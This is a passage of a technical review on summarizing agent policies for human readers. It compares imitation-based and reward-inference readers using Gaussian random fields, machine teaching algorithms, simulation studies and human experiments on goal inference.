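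Lage and colleagues also cite Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005), who describe one mental system that plans and another that chooses actions from past experience. That work is about people's own choices, so it only indirectly supports the idea that people predict an agent's actions in the same way.

### How actions spread through a Gaussian random field

Lage and colleagues turn the idea into a computation with a *Gaussian random field* (GRF). Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, developed this method for classifying data when only a few items have labels. Each state is a node in a graph, and the link between two states has a weight w(s, s′) that represents their similarity. If there are two actions, coded as 1 and 0, the summary fixes the values of the states it shows. The method then gives the other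 states the values f that minimise

E(f) = ½ Σ w(s, s′)(f(s) − f(s′))²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of states. A difference between two strongly linked states adds a lot to the total, so similar states get similar values. At the minimum, the value of each unseen state is the weighted average of its neighbours' values.

The corridor robot makes decisions in four cells: 2, 3, 4 and 6. Put them in a row with equal links between neighbours, and code right as 1 and left as 0. If the summary shows "right in cell 2" and "left in cell 6", the values of the other two cells are

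f(3) = (1 + f(4)) / 2

f(4) = (f(3) + 0) / 2

The solution is 2/3 for cell 3 and 1/3 for cell 4. A drop from 1 to 0 across a single link would make E equal to 1, while three drops of 1/3 make it 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. The values are also probabilities. Someone who starts in cell 3 and moves at random along the links has a 2/3 chance of reaching cell 2 before cell 6.

A value above 1/2 counts as right and a lower one as left. The reader therefore predicts cell 3 correctly and cell 4 incorrectly. In the earlier calculation, this same single error made the reconstructed robot move back and forth for ever without docking. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, such cases are common in imitation learning because a small error can take a policy into states that the examples do not cover. A low error rate on individual actions therefore does not guarantee success when the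 policy runs.

The links matter as much as the examples. Suppose the link between cells 4 and 6 is only a quarter as strong as the others, because cell 6 is on the far side of the dock. The values of cells 3 and 4 then rise to 5/6 and 2/3, and the reader gets both cells right. A reader who copied the nearest example would not know what to do in cell 4, which is two cells away from both examples. The GRF can predict the action there because it also uses the link to cell 3, which the summary does not show.

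This use of unseen states departs from exemplar theory, in which people compare a new item directly with the ones they remember. It also assumes a lot about the reader, because the GRF has access to every state and the similarity of every pair, while a person with a short summary knows little about the states that connect the examples.

The weights depend on which features the reader compares and how quickly similarity falls with distance. In Lage and colleagues' grid world, the IRL reader's only feature is the colour of the current cell. Their IL reader also uses the colours of the neighbouring cells, because the best move depends on what lies nearby. In Pac-Man, the IL reader uses the direction of the nearest food and whether there is a wall or a ghost in each direction, while the IRL reader uses the distance to the food and whether Pac-Man eats it or a ghost catches him. The two readers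 use the same features, a set of six measurements, only in the HIV simulator. In the grid world and Pac-Man, a mismatch between IL and IRL is therefore also a mismatch in features.

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty also found that the cut-off at 1/2 often assigns far too many items to one category when the categories are not clearly separate. In a test on handwritten 1s and 2s, most values came out close to 1, so the method labelled most of the images as the digit 1. Rescaling the values to match the expected share of each category greatly improved accuracy. Lage and colleagues kept the simple cut-off. They could have computed the correction, since the maker of a summary knows how often the agent takes each action, but the corrected method would only describe a reader who also knows these frequencies.

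With more than two actions, the method calculates a separate set of values for each action against all the others. An action that the summary never shows gets a value of zero everywhere, so this reader can never predict it.

### Choosing the example that leaves the fewest errors

Lage and colleagues build the summary one state-action pair at a time. For every pair not yet in the summary, the algorithm adds it provisionally, recalculates the reader's predictions and counts the errors in the states that remain unseen. It keeps the pair that leaves the fewest errors and repeats until the summary is full. In symbols, it chooses the pair ⟨s, a⟩ that minimises

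Σ 1[π̂⁺(s′) ≠ a′]

where π̂⁺ is the reader's policy after seeing the new pair, the sum covers all other unseen pairs ⟨s′, a′⟩, and the bracket counts 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The formula printed in the paper has an equals sign in the bracket, which would make the algorithm look for the fewest correct predictions. This is evidently a slip, because the text describes minimising the errors.

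The procedure comes from *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which items to get answers for. An active learner must average over the possible answers because it does not have them in advance. The maker of a summary already knows what the agent does in every state, so the algorithm can count the errors directly.

In the corridor, with equal links, the six possible two-state summaries do as follows:

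| Cells shown | Values in the unseen cells | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 in cell 4, 1 in cell 6 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 in cell 3, 1 in cell 6 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 in cell 2, 1 in cell 6 | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 2/3 in cell 3, 1/3 in cell 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 in cell 2, 1/2 in cell 4 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 and 6 | 1 in cell 2, 1 in cell 3 | 0 |

The best summary shows the two cells on either side of the point where the robot's action changes. Showing cell 6 lets the learner predict the correct action there, but also makes it more likely to predict left in neighbouring cells. If the summary includes cell 4, this effect stops there. Otherwise it reaches further and may cause an error in another cell.

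The greedy algorithm may miss this summary. After a single example, the reader expects the same action everywhere, so showing cell 2, 3 or 4 leaves one error. If the algorithm breaks the tie by picking cell 4, it adds cell 6 next, which leaves no errors. If it picks cell 2, every second choice leaves at least one error.

This also means that the 63% guarantee for greedy coverage does not apply here. That guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an example never becomes more useful as the summary grows. Adding cell 6 to a summary that contains only cell 2 gains nothing, but adding it to one that contains cells 2 and 4 removes the last error. *Graph-Based Active Learning* (2016) reports a related problem in active learning, where approximate methods for minimising expected error can explore too little or make too little use of the information they already have.

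On the other hand, the algorithm counts wrong predictions, which the summary is meant to reduce, instead of inequalities. It can therefore rank two incomplete summaries by how much they mislead its assumed reader, which SCOT cannot do. But it treats all errors alike, so in a larger world it would choose a summary that causes one error next to the stairs over one that causes two harmless errors.

### Evidence from teaching people to classify images

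Before anyone applied a GRF to policy summaries, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) used one in *Becoming the Expert* to model students who were learning to classify images of, for example, butterflies or Chinese characters. At each step, their algorithm chose the image that would most reduce the student's expected errors on the remaining images. It calculated expected errors by adding up the estimated probabilities of a wrong answer, whereas Lage and colleagues count wrong answers. An image could therefore also score well by making a correct answer more certain.

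The students saw one image at a time, guessed its category and then learned the answer. Afterwards they took a test on new images. The experiment used four image collections, with 25 to 35 students for each combination of method and collection.

| How the teaching images were chosen | Average test score |
|---|---|
| GRF, adapting to the student's answers | 73% |
| At random | 67% |
| The image the model expects the student to get most wrong | 66% |
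| GRF, in a fixed order worked out in advance | 64% |
| The most typical images of each category | 58% |

The adaptive method did significantly better than each of the others. The fixed order did no better than random images, and a policy summary is more like the fixed order. That order assumed a student who always answered correctly, and it could not adapt when a real student made a mistake. The comparison is not exact, because these students had to remember the images during the test, while the reader of a summary can usually keep it in view. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a fixed set of examples to be better than a random one just because it was chosen using a good model of an average reader.

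Johns and colleagues also explain why showing the images a student would get most wrong is a bad idea. Such images tend to be outliers, so the student learns little from them about the rest of the category. The adaptive method had its weakest result, a joint second place, on a collection of leaves whose categories each contained several different-looking species. People often concentrated on one species and overlooked the others. The reader of a policy summary could make the same mistake if the agent takes the same action in several very different situations.

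### Teaching a linear imitator exactly

The GRF method shows how many errors a given summary leaves, but not the smallest summary that would leave none. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, by Shubham Bharti, Stephen Wright, Adish Singla and Xiaojin Zhu, gives an exact theory for a simpler learner. This learner gives each action a score, w·φ(s, a), and picks the action with the highest score. The function φ(s, a) lists the features of taking action a in state s, and the learner must learn the weights w.

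If the agent takes action a in state s, the learner concludes that a scores strictly higher than every alternative b:

w·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0

The sets of weights that satisfy all the inequalities so far form the learner's *version space*. The learner may choose any of them, so the teacher must rule out every set that gives a wrong action in any state. The smallest number of demonstrations that does this is the *teaching dimension* of the policy.

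Many of the inequalities are redundant. Each one has a difference vector, φ(s, a) − φ(s, b), and if that vector is a sum of positive multiples of other difference vectors, their inequalities already imply this one. All such sums form a cone. The directions along its edges, its *extreme rays*, are the only ones that no combination of other directions can produce. Bharti and colleagues prove that a set of demonstrations teaches the whole policy if and only if it includes a difference vector on every extreme ray.

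Their algorithm, Teach using Iterative Elimination (TIE), follows from this result:

1. Calculate the difference vectors for every state and every alternative action.
2. Remove the redundant vectors by linear programming, as SCOT does with its inequalities. One vector is left for each extreme ray.
3. Note which extreme rays each state's demonstration covers.
4. Find the smallest set of states that covers them all.

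The last step, finding the minimum, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Bharti and colleagues show this by expressing any set-cover problem as a teaching problem for this learner. The practical version of TIE makes the same greedy choice as SCOT.

According to the paper, the greedy version needs at most log(|A| − 1) times the minimum number of demonstrations, where |A| is the number of actions. This cannot be true for small numbers of actions, because with two actions the factor would be log 1, which is zero. The usual set-cover factor, here 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(|A| − 1), is 1 for two actions and about 2.3 for six.

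Even with this correction, the guarantee is useful because the factor depends on the number of actions, not the number of states or inequalities. A single decision can cover at most one extreme ray for each rejected alternative. The same limit applies to SCOT if it shows single decisions, but a long trajectory can cover many inequalities at once, so the limit for trajectories is looser.

### Two boards for a rule about 15,624

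Bharti and colleagues illustrate the theory with a game. A board has six slots, and each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in their number of edges. At least one slot has a diamond, so there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie.

The learner describes each slot by two features, its position from 1 to 6 and the number of edges of its diamond (0 if the slot is empty). It scores a slot as p × position + e × edges and must find suitable weights p and e. Each board allows five wrong choices, so the whole policy implies 5 × 15,624 = 78,120 inequalities, two of which imply all the rest.

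A board with only two triangles, in slots 5 and 6, shows the first of these inequalities. The agent picks slot 6. Both shapes have the same number of edges, so the agent must favour the higher position, which means p > 0.

The other board has a square in slot 1, the leftmost slot, and a triangle in slot 6. The agent picks the square, so one extra edge must outweigh five positions, which gives e > 5p.

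Any weights that satisfy both inequalities produce the right choice on every board. No single board can establish both, because the agent has to pick slot 1 to show that e > 5p, and slot 1 can never be the rightmost diamond in a tie.

An easier choice would teach the learner less. Suppose the square is in slot 1 and the triangle in slot 2. A learner with p = 1 and e = 2 gives the square 9 points and the triangle 8, so its weights lead to the right choice on this board. If the triangle moves to slot 6, it scores 12, and the learner wrongly picks it. The useful demonstration is the one in which the rejected diamond comes as close to winning as the rule allows.

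The reduction from 15,624 boards to two depends on the learner's assumptions. A GRF reader given the same two boards sees the agent choose only slots 1 and 6, so it can never predict slots 2 to 5, which are the right answer on 9,900 of the boards. A person who uses different features from the linear learner could also infer a different rule from the two examples, and Bharti and colleagues did not test any people.

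In the experiments, TIE found a teaching set of two boards, and its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of boards. The experiments also included the "polygon tower", an artificial family of problems with states numbered from 2 to n. A demonstration in state s covers s evenly spaced directions around a circle, so state 6 also covers everything that states 2 and 3 do. The smallest teaching set consists of the states that do not divide any other state, which are those above n/2. The paper's proposition has the division the wrong way round, but the proof has it right. The greedy version found the smallest set for all twelve values of n tested, from 3 to 44. Its running time grew roughly as n to the power of 4.67, so doubling n made it about 25 times as long.

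Both tests use problems with known solutions, and policies that fit the learner's features exactly. The theory requires this fit, but it does not require the policy to be good. If a neural network's policy doesn't fit the features, no weights satisfy all the inequalities, and TIE cannot teach the policy. Bharti and colleagues describe their work as the first formal treatment of optimal teaching for linear behaviour cloning. There seems to be no later extension to learners that use neural networks, and no test of the method on human readers.

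### Features now and features later

TIE and SCOT both work by covering half-spaces. They differ in the vectors they compare, which are immediate features for IL and expected feature counts for IRL:

- IL: w·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0
- IRL: w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

If features can describe actions as well as states and the discount factor is zero, later steps contribute nothing and μ(s, a) equals φ(s, a). The two inequalities are then identical except in how they treat ties. A linear imitator therefore works like an IRL reader who believes that the agent maximises only its immediate reward.

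The six-cell grid shows how this changes the value of an example. Suppose the linear imitator's only features are the colours of the cell that an action leads to.

| Decision | What the IL reader infers | What the IRL reader infers |
|---|---|---|
| Top right: down instead of left | white scores higher than grey | grey ≤ 3 × white |
| Bottom middle: left instead of up | white scores higher than grey | grey ≤ white |
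| Bottom right: left instead of up | a contradiction | white ≤ 0 |

The IL reader treats the decisions in the top right and the bottom middle as interchangeable, because in both the agent steps onto a white cell when it could have stepped onto a grey one. The IRL reader also considers that the detour from the top right adds two steps, while from the bottom middle both routes are equally long. The IRL reader therefore learns more from the top-right decision about how bad the grey cell is.

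In the bottom right, both actions lead to a white cell, so the difference vector is zero and no weights can make one action score higher than the other. The imitator needs another feature, such as the direction of the exit, to distinguish them. The IRL reader does not, because going up would lead to a longer path with more white cells.

An imitator learns most from a choice between actions that seem nearly equally good based on their immediate features, whereas an IRL reader learns most from a choice between routes that are nearly equally good in the long run. An IRL reader may learn a great deal about the agent's goal from a fork in a maze, but an imitator learns nothing from it if both branches look the same at the start.

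The reverse happens when two routes are equally good and the agent always takes the same one. An IRL summary can leave this habit out, because the other route is just as good. Under the imitator's strict inequality, the habit counts as a real preference, so an IL summary may use up examples conveying it.

This parallel is between SCOT and TIE, and does not extend to the GRF, Lage and colleagues' IL method, which does not use half-spaces. The GRF chooses separate states by counting wrong predictions, while their version of SCOT chooses trajectories by counting inequalities. Their IL and IRL summaries therefore differ both in how examples are selected and in how the reader is assumed to think, and either difference could make one kind of summary more faithful than the other.

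## How faithful are the two kinds of summary, and must extraction match reconstruction?

Lage and colleagues answered both questions with one set of simulations. They made IL and IRL summaries of the same policies, gave every summary to both a simulated IL reader and a simulated IRL reader, and measured how well each reader reconstructed the policy. An arrow shows the pairing, with the extraction model first, so IL→IRL means that the summary was extracted for an IL reader but given to an IRL reader, which inferred a reward from it.

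### Three policies to rebuild

The simplest of the three worlds is a 9x9 grid with cells of five colours. The reward depends only on a cell's colour, with the values 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 assigned at random, one to each colour. Lage and colleagues computed the agent's policy with a discount factor of 0.95, using value iteration, a planning method that finds the best action in every state.

The Pac-Man world is a 6x7 grid with one food pellet in the middle, walls on three sides of it, and a ghost that always moves towards Pac-Man. The agent did not learn its policy here either. It follows a fixed rule of heading for the nearest food it can reach without hitting the ghost.

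The agent in the HIV simulator has four possible actions, one for each combination of its two drugs. Its policy comes from fitted Q iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates Q-values from a batch of recorded experience. Such a policy is not guaranteed to be optimal for any reward.

| | Grid | Pac-Man | HIV simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the policy | planning | fixed rule | learning |
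| IL reader's features | colours of the cell and its neighbours | direction of the food, and any wall or ghost in each direction | six measurements |
| IRL reader's features | colour of the cell | distance to the food, and whether Pac-Man eats it or gets caught | the same six measurements |
| States in the summary | 24 | 12 | 24 |

Lage and colleagues tried summaries of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 states to choose a size. For IL they also varied how similarity between states falls with distance, and for IRL they tried trajectories of one to four steps. They ran each combination 75 times with the matched reader. In Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, they chose the smallest size beyond which the same settings remained the best. In the grid, the IL reader kept improving as summaries grew, so they applied this rule only to the IRL reader.

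The summaries are short, but the environments are also small. A summary of 24 states covers 30% of the cells in the grid, but would cover only a tiny fraction of the states an agent might meet in a large game.

### Which reader rebuilds the policy better?

Averaged over 75 runs, IL→IL was more accurate than IRL→IRL in the HIV simulator and Pac-Man, but less accurate in the grid. The more accurate method also did better on value difference in the HIV simulator and the grid, while the two methods were about equal on this measure in Pac-Man.

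Lage and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how well each reader's model can represent the policy. In the grid, the IRL reader has exactly the right model, because the agent maximises a reward based on colour. The imitator's input covers only the current cell and its neighbours. If the five colours are equally common, about a third of the cells away from the edge have no cell of the best colour in that input (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). There, the agent may be heading for a target outside the imitator's input.

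The imitator also has few patterns to compare, because the summary shows at most 24 of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible colour patterns for a cell and its four neighbours. This probably explains why larger summaries kept helping it.

In Pac-Man, the imitator's features are almost the same as the inputs of the agent's rule. They give the direction of the food at any distance and any obstacle next to Pac-Man. The IRL reader has to find a reward that produces the same behaviour as a rule that wasn't derived from a reward. It still did about as well as the imitator on value difference, so its additional errors seem to have had little effect on value. Some of these errors may have been different routes of the same length.

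The HIV policy gives similar patients similar treatment, so an imitator who has seen a similar patient will usually be right. This is also why grouping the patients' states into clusters lost so little information. A reader using IRL has to explain a learned policy with a reward that is linear in the six measurements, and then plan with the coarse clusters.

These results partly reflect the features that the researchers chose, so they do not show that imitation suits games and medicine while reward inference suits navigation. Both the grid and Pac-Man involve finding a way to a target, but only the Pac-Man imitator is given the target's direction. An imitator given the direction of the nearest high-reward cell might do much better in the grid.

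### How much accuracy does a mismatch cost?

A reader nearly always rebuilt the policy best from the summary chosen for its own way of reasoning, even if that reader was generally the less accurate one in that world. The accuracies below are measured over all states outside the summary, for the four summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people.

| Pairing | HIV simulator | Grid |
|---|---|---|
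| IL→IL | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| IL→IRL | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| IRL→IL | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| IRL→IRL | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Lage and colleagues chose these summaries because matched readers did better on them. The figures show the size of the effect in four hand-picked cases, and the evidence for the pattern comes from the averages over 75 runs. The HIV summaries here have only 12 states, to fit on one page, and IRL→IRL does slightly better than IL→IL, contrary to the average result with 24 states.

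Random guessing would be 20% accurate in the grid and 25% accurate in the HIV simulator. In the grid, the IRL reader did no better than chance with an IL summary, but got 91% of the actions right with an IRL summary of the same length. The imitator did barely better than chance with an IRL summary.

The loss was smallest in the HIV simulator, where the imitator still reached an accuracy of 0.76 with an IRL summary. Some of that accuracy may come from predicting the most common treatments. On nine test states in which the agent's four actions were about equally frequent, the same imitator got only three right. Lage and colleagues also chose these states to show the pattern, so the drop may be exaggerated.

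For these four summaries, the wrong summary lowers the IRL reader's accuracy by 0.47 in the HIV simulator and 0.71 in the grid, compared with 0.13 and 0.39 for the imitator. The IL summary therefore gives the higher expected accuracy only if more than 78% of readers are imitators in the HIV simulator, or more than 65% in the grid. Someone who does not know how the audience will reason, and assumes an even mix of readers, would do better with the IRL summary in both worlds.

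Lage and colleagues report two exceptions to the rule that summaries work best when extraction matches reconstruction. In Pac-Man, reconstruction by IRL did about as well from an IL summary as from an IRL summary, on both accuracy and value difference. The inferred reward there has only three weights, so many different sets of 12 states may be enough to determine them.

The other exception is the imitator in the HIV simulator that was given an IRL summary made of four-step trajectories. Its accuracy was low because it often chose a different treatment from the agent, but its value difference was also low because the simulated patients did about as well. Such a summary would be adequate for judging how well patients will do, but not for a doctor who needs to know which drug the agent will give.

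### Why a good summary can fail the other reader

A robot in a corridor of nine cells shows how this happens. The corridor has a wall at each end and a charging dock in cell 5. The robot goes right in cells 1 to 4 and left in cells 6 to 9, and the episode ends when it reaches the dock. A reader therefore has eight decisions to learn.

An ideal IRL reader knows how the robot moves and that only the dock can carry a reward, but not whether that reward is positive or negative. The single pair "right in cell 4" shows that it is positive, because the robot steps onto the dock when it could have turned away. Planning with a positive reward for the dock gives the correct action in all seven unseen cells.

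A nearest-neighbour imitator copies the action from the closest cell in the summary. Given the same pair, it predicts "right" in every cell. This is correct in cells 1 to 3 and wrong in cells 6 to 9, so its accuracy is 3/7, or 43%. A robot following this reconstructed policy never docks if it starts to the right of the dock, so it loses half of its average return.

Adding "left in cell 6" lets the imitator get all six remaining cells right. The second pair is redundant for the IRL reader, because every decision in the corridor implies the same inequality, that the dock's reward is not negative. SCOT therefore covers everything with one pair. With a budget of two, the version of SCOT that Lage and colleagues used would choose the second pair at random. In three cases out of seven, that pair would be on the same side of the dock as the first, and the imitator would still be wrong about the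 whole of the other side.

The reverse failure also occurs if the IRL reader knows less. Suppose this reader believes the robot is heading for one particular cell, and the reader has to work out which one.

| Summary | Imitator's correct predictions | IRL reader who knows about the dock | Goals left for a reader who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| right in 4 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 | cells 5 to 9 |
| right in 3, right in 4 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | cells 5 to 9 |
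| right in 1, left in 9 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | cells 2 to 8 |
| right in 4, left in 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | cell 5 |

For the imitator, the last two summaries are equally good. The outermost pair works because the halfway point between cells 1 and 9 happens to be the dock. But that pair leaves a reader who is looking for a goal with seven candidates. If this reader settles on cell 8, three of the six predictions will be wrong.

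Of the 28 possible two-cell summaries, 10 let the imitator reproduce the policy without error, but only one of those 10 identifies the goal. An algorithm that counts the imitator's errors cannot distinguish that one from the other nine. A mismatch between extraction and reconstruction does harm here because many summaries that tie under one criterion differ greatly under the other.

With a budget of two, the pair "right in 4, left in 6" lets all three readers predict the policy perfectly, so there is no trade-off between them. With a budget of one, no summary gives the imitator more than three correct predictions. In a larger world, the two readers may need such different examples that no short summary works for both.

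The grid of Lage and colleagues probably comes closer to this. The imitator needs to see many colour patterns, while the IRL reader needs the decisions that show how the agent trades colours off against each other. IL summaries also consist of separate states, whereas maximum-entropy IRL works from the features an agent collects along a path, and a single step shows very little of that path. The poor result of IL→IRL may therefore be due to the format of the summary as well as the choice of states.

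### Summaries that survive a mismatch

In a short companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) examined whether some summaries work for both readers. They used the same three worlds but longer summaries, of 48 states for the grid and 24 for each of the other two. They averaged accuracy over 20 runs and did not report value differences.

Every reader again did best with a summary chosen for it. But in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, some summaries lost less than others when the reader changed:

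- In Pac-Man, the imitator rebuilt the policy more accurately from an IRL summary of two-step trajectories than from one of three or four steps.
- In the HIV simulator, IRL summaries with two-step or three-step trajectories were better for the imitator than those with four steps.
- Also in the HIV simulator, the IRL reader did better with an IL summary if the extraction model assumed that similarity between patients falls off slowly with distance.

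Short trajectories probably have an advantage because they give the imitator more varied states. A summary of 24 states can hold twelve trajectories of two steps, each with a separate starting point, or six of four steps. Consecutive states tend to be alike, so the longer trajectories often repeat information already in the summary.

No summary of the grid was faithful when extraction and reconstruction used different methods, even though a 48-state summary covers 59% of the grid's cells. Showing more of the agent's behaviour does not necessarily make up for a wrong assumption about how the reader will reconstruct the policy.

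The companion paper also affects how to read the main study, in which Lage and colleagues kept only the settings that worked best for the matched reader. This would have removed any setting that was slightly worse for that reader, even if it was much better for the mismatched one. The mismatched results therefore show what happens when the maker of a summary ignores the possibility of a mismatch, rather than the best result a cautious maker could achieve.

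When a reader could be either of two types, the best choice is sometimes one that suits neither perfectly. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot arm that moves towards a cup or a plate while an observer tries to work out which. One type of observer learns most from exaggerated movements, and the other from direct ones.

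Each observer has a model of how likely the robot is to choose each of six paths, three per object. The first type expects a direct path to the true goal with a probability of 0.1, a slightly exaggerated one with 0.3 and a fully exaggerated one with 0.45. For the second type, the figures are 0.35, 0.2 and 0.15. Suppose that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the three paths to the other object, and that the observer starts out undecided. Bayes' rule then gives the following confidence in the true goal after one movement:

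| Robot's path | Observer who favours exaggeration | Observer who favours directness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| Slightly exaggerated | 86% | 67% | 76% |
| Fully exaggerated | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The slightly exaggerated path has the highest average, though it is not the best path for either observer. The simulation averaged over 100,000 observers, with equal numbers of both types. A robot that considered both types chose this path, and after one movement it had taught the observers more on average than robots that assumed a single type. The margin in the table is small and would disappear if most observers were of one type.

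### Mismatches between readers who both infer rewards

Two readers who both use IRL can still need different summaries. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), by Sandy Huang and three co-authors, tested this with a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road with one other vehicle. The car's reward is a weighted sum of five features: distance to the other vehicle, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The reader sees the car drive in a few situations and has to infer the weights.

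An exact reader rules out all weights under which the observed drive is not optimal. An approximate reader either keeps weights whose optimal drive is close enough to the observed one, or treats weights as less likely as that distance grows. Drives can count as close if they have similar rewards, similar positions on the road (the Euclidean version) or the same strategy, such as merging ahead of the other vehicle. Huang's team chose a sequence of drives for each model of the reader, then tested every sequence on every reader and recorded the probability the reader assigned to the correct weights.

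The matched sequence was best for every reader. The paper notes that this is by design, because the algorithm chose the sequence to maximise the probability being measured. The same is largely true of Lage and colleagues' results, because their IL algorithm directly minimises the imitator's errors. It is therefore unsurprising that matched summaries do better, but the simulations also show how much is lost when the assumption about the reader is wrong.

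The exact reader learned equally well from every sequence, even a random one. The sequence chosen for it was a single drive, which ruled out all other weights. In the car example, that drive is the equivalent of "right in cell 4". An IRL reader with perfect inference needs so little information that a summary designed for it can leave other readers with too little. Sequences designed for Euclidean readers, however, worked well for several other readers.

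*Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019) extended this work by analysing wrong assumptions about the reader. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), describes the analysis in detail.

One test concerned a reader who overlooks either acceleration or turning, and so can at best learn how the car weighs the four other features. Teaching became much less effective, and almost no sequence worked for the exact reader. With either feature missing, the drive that the reader would consider optimal differed from the real one in half of the situations shown. An exact reader then rules out the weights it should learn, because they do not explain what the car did. The sequence designed for a given type of inference was also no longer always the best one for readers of that type, so matching the reader's type of inference is not enough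 if the features are wrong.

The opposite error seemed harmless. If the reader considered a feature that the car ignored, teaching worked as well as when both used the same features. However, the analysis counted any weight for the extra feature as correct. A reader could conclude that the car avoids sudden braking, when the car gives braking no weight, and still be scored as fully correct. Huang notes that this may not be acceptable in practice.

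The analysis also varied how readily an approximate reader rejects a set of weights. Readers who were half as ready as assumed learned almost nothing from any sequence. Readers who were twice as ready learned well from most sequences designed for approximate readers, but not from random drives or from the single drive designed for the exact reader. It is therefore safer to assume that readers draw weak conclusions from each example and to show them more examples. If they draw stronger conclusions, the main drawback is that the summary is longer than necessary.

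### How far the case for matching reaches

Huang's result on missing features complicates the comparison between IL and IRL, because a difference in features can ruin a summary by itself. The two readers in the grid have different features, so the large losses there cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

Only the HIV simulator comes close to a clean test of whether reasoning alone matters, because both readers use the same features there. A mismatch between extraction and reconstruction still reduced the accuracy of both. However, the readers differ in more than their reasoning, since only the IRL reader works with clustered states.

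The simulations also include only one imitator and one IRL reader. The nearest-neighbour imitator in the corridor and the Gaussian random field can reconstruct different behaviour from the same summary, as can an exact and an approximate IRL reader. "Matched" in this study means that a particular algorithm produced the summary for a particular program, not that any IRL summary will suit any reader who thinks in terms of goals.

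Even the IRL→IRL pairing is only an approximate match, because the guarantee for SCOT in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is not stated specifically for maximum-entropy IRL. An algorithm that chose examples by testing them with maximum-entropy IRL, as the IL algorithm does with its imitator, might produce better IRL summaries. The advantage of matching extraction to maximum-entropy IRL reconstruction could then be larger than reported.

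Readers can also differ in whether they consider that someone chose the examples. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* studies this for a robot that learns a person's objective. A literal robot treats the person's actions as ordinary behaviour, while a pedagogic one assumes the person chose them to be informative. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the robot and the person share a payoff, the literal interpretation is more robust to a wrong assumption about how the person chose their actions. Experiments with human data supported this.

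In a policy summary the roles are reversed because a person learns about an agent, so the result may not carry over. It still suggests a risk for Brown and Niekum's modified Bayesian learner, which draws conclusions from what a good teacher would have shown. Those conclusions could be wrong if the examples were chosen by an importance ranking instead of SCOT.

No one seems to have published a replication of the 2019 simulations or tested the same mismatch with large neural-network policies. Of the three original policies, only the one for HIV came from reinforcement learning. Later researchers have mostly either kept a single model of the reader or changed the form of the summary. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) observes that work based on machine teaching typically assumes an IRL reader, and its own method also builds on IRL.

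Admoni and colleagues object that summaries made of demonstrations depend too much on the user's interpretation. Their language model describes the patterns in words, so the reader no longer has to find them. Saulières describes another alternative, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, which lists the landmarks the agent tries to reach and the order in which it must reach them. The reader does not need to infer the agent's intermediate goals from its actions, but still has to work out how the agent gets from one landmark to the next.

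## Do people who read a summary imitate the agent or infer its goal?

Lage and colleagues programmed the readers in their simulations to either imitate the agent or infer its reward. They also gave summaries to 147 people to find out what human readers do. Most of those who saw the HIV agent described imitating it. In the grid, more people described inferring a goal than imitating, though over half gave answers too vague to classify. Earlier research on how people make sense of behaviour gives some reason to expect both imitation and goal inference.

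### Predicting an agent from its goal

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled an observer who assumes that an agent usually takes a short route to its goal but sometimes errs. The observer infers the place the agent is trying to reach, much as Bayesian IRL infers a list of reward weights.

Their third experiment resembles reading a policy summary. Twenty-three people watched an agent cross a 17-by-8 grid to a marked goal. After each path, they saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one that passed through a particular square, and rated which was more likely. Earlier paths stayed on the screen.

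If the agent had detoured through a square when no wall was in the way, people came to expect it to take the indirect route through that square. They grew more confident as paths from other starting points passed through the square too. If the agent had detoured to get around a wall, they did not expect it to repeat the detour. A model that allowed for an intermediate goal had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings, compared with −0.03 for a model with only a final goal.

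An imitator who copies moves from nearby squares would have little reason to treat a detour differently because of a wall. The result counts against pure copying, although Baker and colleagues did not fit a model of imitation. The instructions also made goal inference easy by describing the agents as intelligent aliens. Participants only had to compare two routes, whereas the reader of a summary has to come up with the action.

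Simpler cues can also produce the same judgements. In the first experiment, people rated an agent's likely goal while it was still moving. A rule of thumb based only on the agent's current heading predicted their ratings almost as well (0.96) as the best planning model (0.97). The two sets of predictions differed mainly when the latest moves fitted two goals equally well but an earlier part of the path favoured one of them. In those cases, people took the whole path into account.

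### Predicting an agent by copying it

The work that Lage and colleagues cite in support of imitation did not involve people watching an agent. Medin and Schaffer's participants sorted items into categories. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan present a theory of how animals choose their own actions and compare it with data from rats.

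In the experiments they discuss, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect food. The experimenters make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and test whether it still presses the lever when no food arrives. The rat presses less after moderate training, but presses as much as before after extensive training on a simple task.

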